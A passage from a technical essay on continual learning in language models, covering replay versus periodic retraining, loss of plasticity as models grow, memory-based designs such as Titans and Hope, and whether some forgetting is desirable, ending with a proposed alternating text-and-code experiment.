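| Half replay, with a falling peak learning rate | 440 billion | −0.002 | +0.016 |
| Equal share for every month so far | 440 billion | +0.001 | +0.044 |
| Retraining about every two years | 1,160 billion | −0.003 | +0.037 |

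Replaying old data for half of each month's tokens and lowering the peak learning rate over the years did nearly as well on earlier months as periodic retraining. It did better on the current month, because the latest retrained model could be up to two years out of date, and it took 2.6 times less computation. Giving every month an equal share of the tokens gave worse results on current data, because by the end less than 1% of each month's training data was new.

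The comparison somewhat favors continual training because, by July 2024, the continual model had trained on 440 billion tokens and the last retrained model on 220 billion. With 220 billion tokens, the same replay method was 0.025 nats worse than the retrained model on earlier months and 0.055 nats worse on current ones. Continual training with replay saves computation over the whole series, but training on all the data together gives a better model for the same number of tokens.

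Replay helped on some documentation but not all. On documentation for NumPy, a Python library that dates from 1995, half replay reduced the excess loss on current versions from 0.070 to 0.038 nats. On documentation for PyTorch, which first appeared in 2016, it raised the loss from 0.002 nats below the baseline to 0.032 above it. Li and colleagues attribute the increase to the large share of replayed pages that predate PyTorch. A developer who wants low loss on current PyTorch questions should replay less of the distant past, although the model will then retain less from old web pages.

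### Loss of plasticity

A model can also lose plasticity, which means it improves less than it used to from the same amount of training on new data. Loss of plasticity is separate from forgetting, though both can occur in the same model. Marek and colleagues say it could complicate their replay results, most of which involved only one new task.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for this decline in transformers with 5 million to 314 million non-embedding parameters. The models trained on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model every time.

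At first, practice with other languages made most of the larger models quicker to learn Vietnamese. Later this benefit shrank, and learning became slower. The decline began right after the first cycle in the two smallest models but only after the seventh in the model with 83 million parameters. The researchers fitted the point at which it began with

$$T = 1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269},$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters excluding embeddings and $T$ the number of 5-billion-token training blocks. Doubling the size of the model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For 1 billion parameters, the formula gives 1.8 trillion tokens, and for 7 billion about 9 trillion.

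Both predictions go well beyond the models used for the fit, though the 1-billion figure roughly agrees with other work, in which models of that size became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of pretraining. The researchers describe the effect as relatively small, and transfer between particular languages often obscured it. The effect may therefore matter little for a single phase of training on code, but a great deal for a model that must learn for decades.

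Models trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages also became slower to learn Vietnamese, so abrupt switches between languages are not the only cause of the decline. It took 475 billion tokens of mixed training for the 27-million-parameter model to learn Vietnamese less well than at the first test, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Weights grew, some units became nearly inactive, and some attention heads spread their attention almost evenly, but none of these changes consistently tracked the decline.

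Resetting all of a model's weights restores its ability to learn but erases what it knows. *FIRE* (2026) compared such a reset with continued training of a language model. The advantage of continued training shrank as the initial training got longer, but the reset model still did no better. The paper's proposed method, a partial reset, kept its performance even after the longest initial training. Evaluations of lifelong learning therefore need to measure how fast the model learns something new at each stage, which retention tests leave out.

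### Where should new knowledge go?

The case for replay and periodic retraining rests on results such as those of Li and colleagues. Occasional retraining from scratch avoids both accumulated damage and lost plasticity, and developers know how to do it. But they must keep the old data and repeat a great deal of work. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts electricity prices and trains a new model every month on the previous 12 months of data. This system wastes the computation spent on earlier models and can never develop a skill that takes more than a year of data to learn. Replaying older data would ease the second problem, but only if someone has kept the data and knows which parts are still correct.

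Others would store new knowledge in a separate memory and leave most of the network unchanged. The essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two designs from Google researchers. In Titans, a small network inside the model updates its weights during use, making larger changes for more surprising input. Hope has a chain of blocks that update at different rates, so fast blocks can learn new information while slow ones preserve older knowledge. In one experiment, a Llama 3 model with such blocks learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang from material in its context. With three update rates, it did nearly as well as when it learned only one of the languages.

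These memories can be updated without retraining the whole model, and their size stays fixed. But the fixed size limits how much they can hold, and the patches to an n-gram table described earlier show that a stable memory may have learned little. The largest Titans experiment used 760 million parameters. Giving each user a separately updated memory would make it harder to serve many users in one batch, because users would no longer share all their weights.

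*Infinite-Parameter LLMs* (Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proposes a related design in which a small network generates temporary weight changes from whatever the user supplies. During the session, the system keeps updating its estimate of what those changes should be. The paper's main argument is that this saves computation, because the model doesn't have to reprocess information stored in its weights with every request, as it does with information in a prompt.

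Freezing a model's weights, however, prevents forgetting. Its developers can put new information in the prompt or in files that the model searches when needed. Most AI systems already retain information between sessions this way, and context windows can hold a million tokens or more. The essay compares this approach to building an aeroplane without flapping wings, since a machine need not learn the way people do. External storage is also easy to inspect and correct, and deleting a file removes its effect completely.

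That argument is strong for new facts but much weaker for an entire domain. The 140 billion tokens of code that Thérien and colleagues used would fill a million-token window 140,000 times, and looking up a few relevant files is no substitute for having learned to program. Keeping information in the context also doesn't guarantee that the model will use it. In the translation experiment, an ordinary model became much worse at the first language when material on the second was added to its context.

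The remaining position is that some forgetting is desirable. A model with finite capacity can't store an endless stream of data, so it should forget whatever is least likely to be useful again. Kumar and colleagues add that such a model never finishes learning, because it may have to drop one thing to make room for another even if the world stays the same. In expert tracking, *Soft-Bayes* (2019) similarly suggests that it may be desirable to forget experts that have not been best for a long time. The PyTorch results show the practical benefit of giving less weight to old data.

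Limited capacity is a reason to choose what a model forgets, but training on code damages text predictions regardless of how often people will need them. Ordinary text is also one of the domains a language model is least likely to stop needing. The argument from finite capacity is therefore persuasive for forgetting superseded software manuals, but much less so for forgetting English.

These positions are largely compatible. A developer could store changing facts outside the model, use replay when teaching it a new domain, and retrain it when it becomes slow to learn. The main disagreement is about skills that take billions of tokens to learn and keep changing afterwards. External storage can't hold these skills, and nobody has yet shown that a small writable memory can.

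### From one shift to a lifetime of shifts

The evidence from long training sequences does not support estimating total forgetting by multiplying the damage from one phase. One code phase raised the text loss of Thérien and colleagues' dense model by 0.114 nats, so ten would raise it by 1.14 nats if the damage simply added up. But after training only on new web data month by month, the models of Li and colleagues were on average just 0.082 nats worse on earlier months than a model trained on everything. By contrast, a single switch to German without replay raised the loss by about 1.1 nats. The baselines differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the number of shifts matters less than how different the new data are and how much of the old material recurs in them.

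Repeated shifts could also be harder than the first. A small model may have spare capacity for code but not for the ten domains after it. The order of domains can matter too, as it did for CMP, whose forgetting nearly doubled when the order was reversed. A fixed amount of replay also has to cover more domains after each shift. If replay makes up 1% of training and is split evenly among ten earlier domains, each gets 0.1%. In the formula Bethune and colleagues fitted for code, 1% replay divides the main part of forgetting by 5.5, but 0.1% divides it by only 1.8. They fitted that formula to one shift with one old domain, so it can't predict how ten would interact.

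Returning to text could make later shifts easier. Each return is another opportunity for training to reach weights that suit both domains, and alternating often enough begins to resemble joint training. However, the 10,000-token recovery in the invented example is only an assumption. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, recovery of French was almost immediate after 3 million tokens of English but slow after 33 million. The extra loss from each return may therefore depend on the length of the absence, so a calculation with a constant 2,250 nats would be too simple.

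Alternating text and code ten or more times would test this directly. Each time the model returned to text or code, researchers would add up its excess loss until it recovered its previous level. They would also train a copy on an unfamiliar language to measure plasticity, then discard it. The experiment would need to vary the length of the phases and include a joint model and a pair of frozen experts as baselines. If the total excess loss fell from one cycle to the next, the single-shift results would overstate the effect of forgetting over a model's lifetime. If it rose while the copies also learned more slowly, the amount forgotten after the first code phase, even if small, would not reliably predict the effects of later phases.
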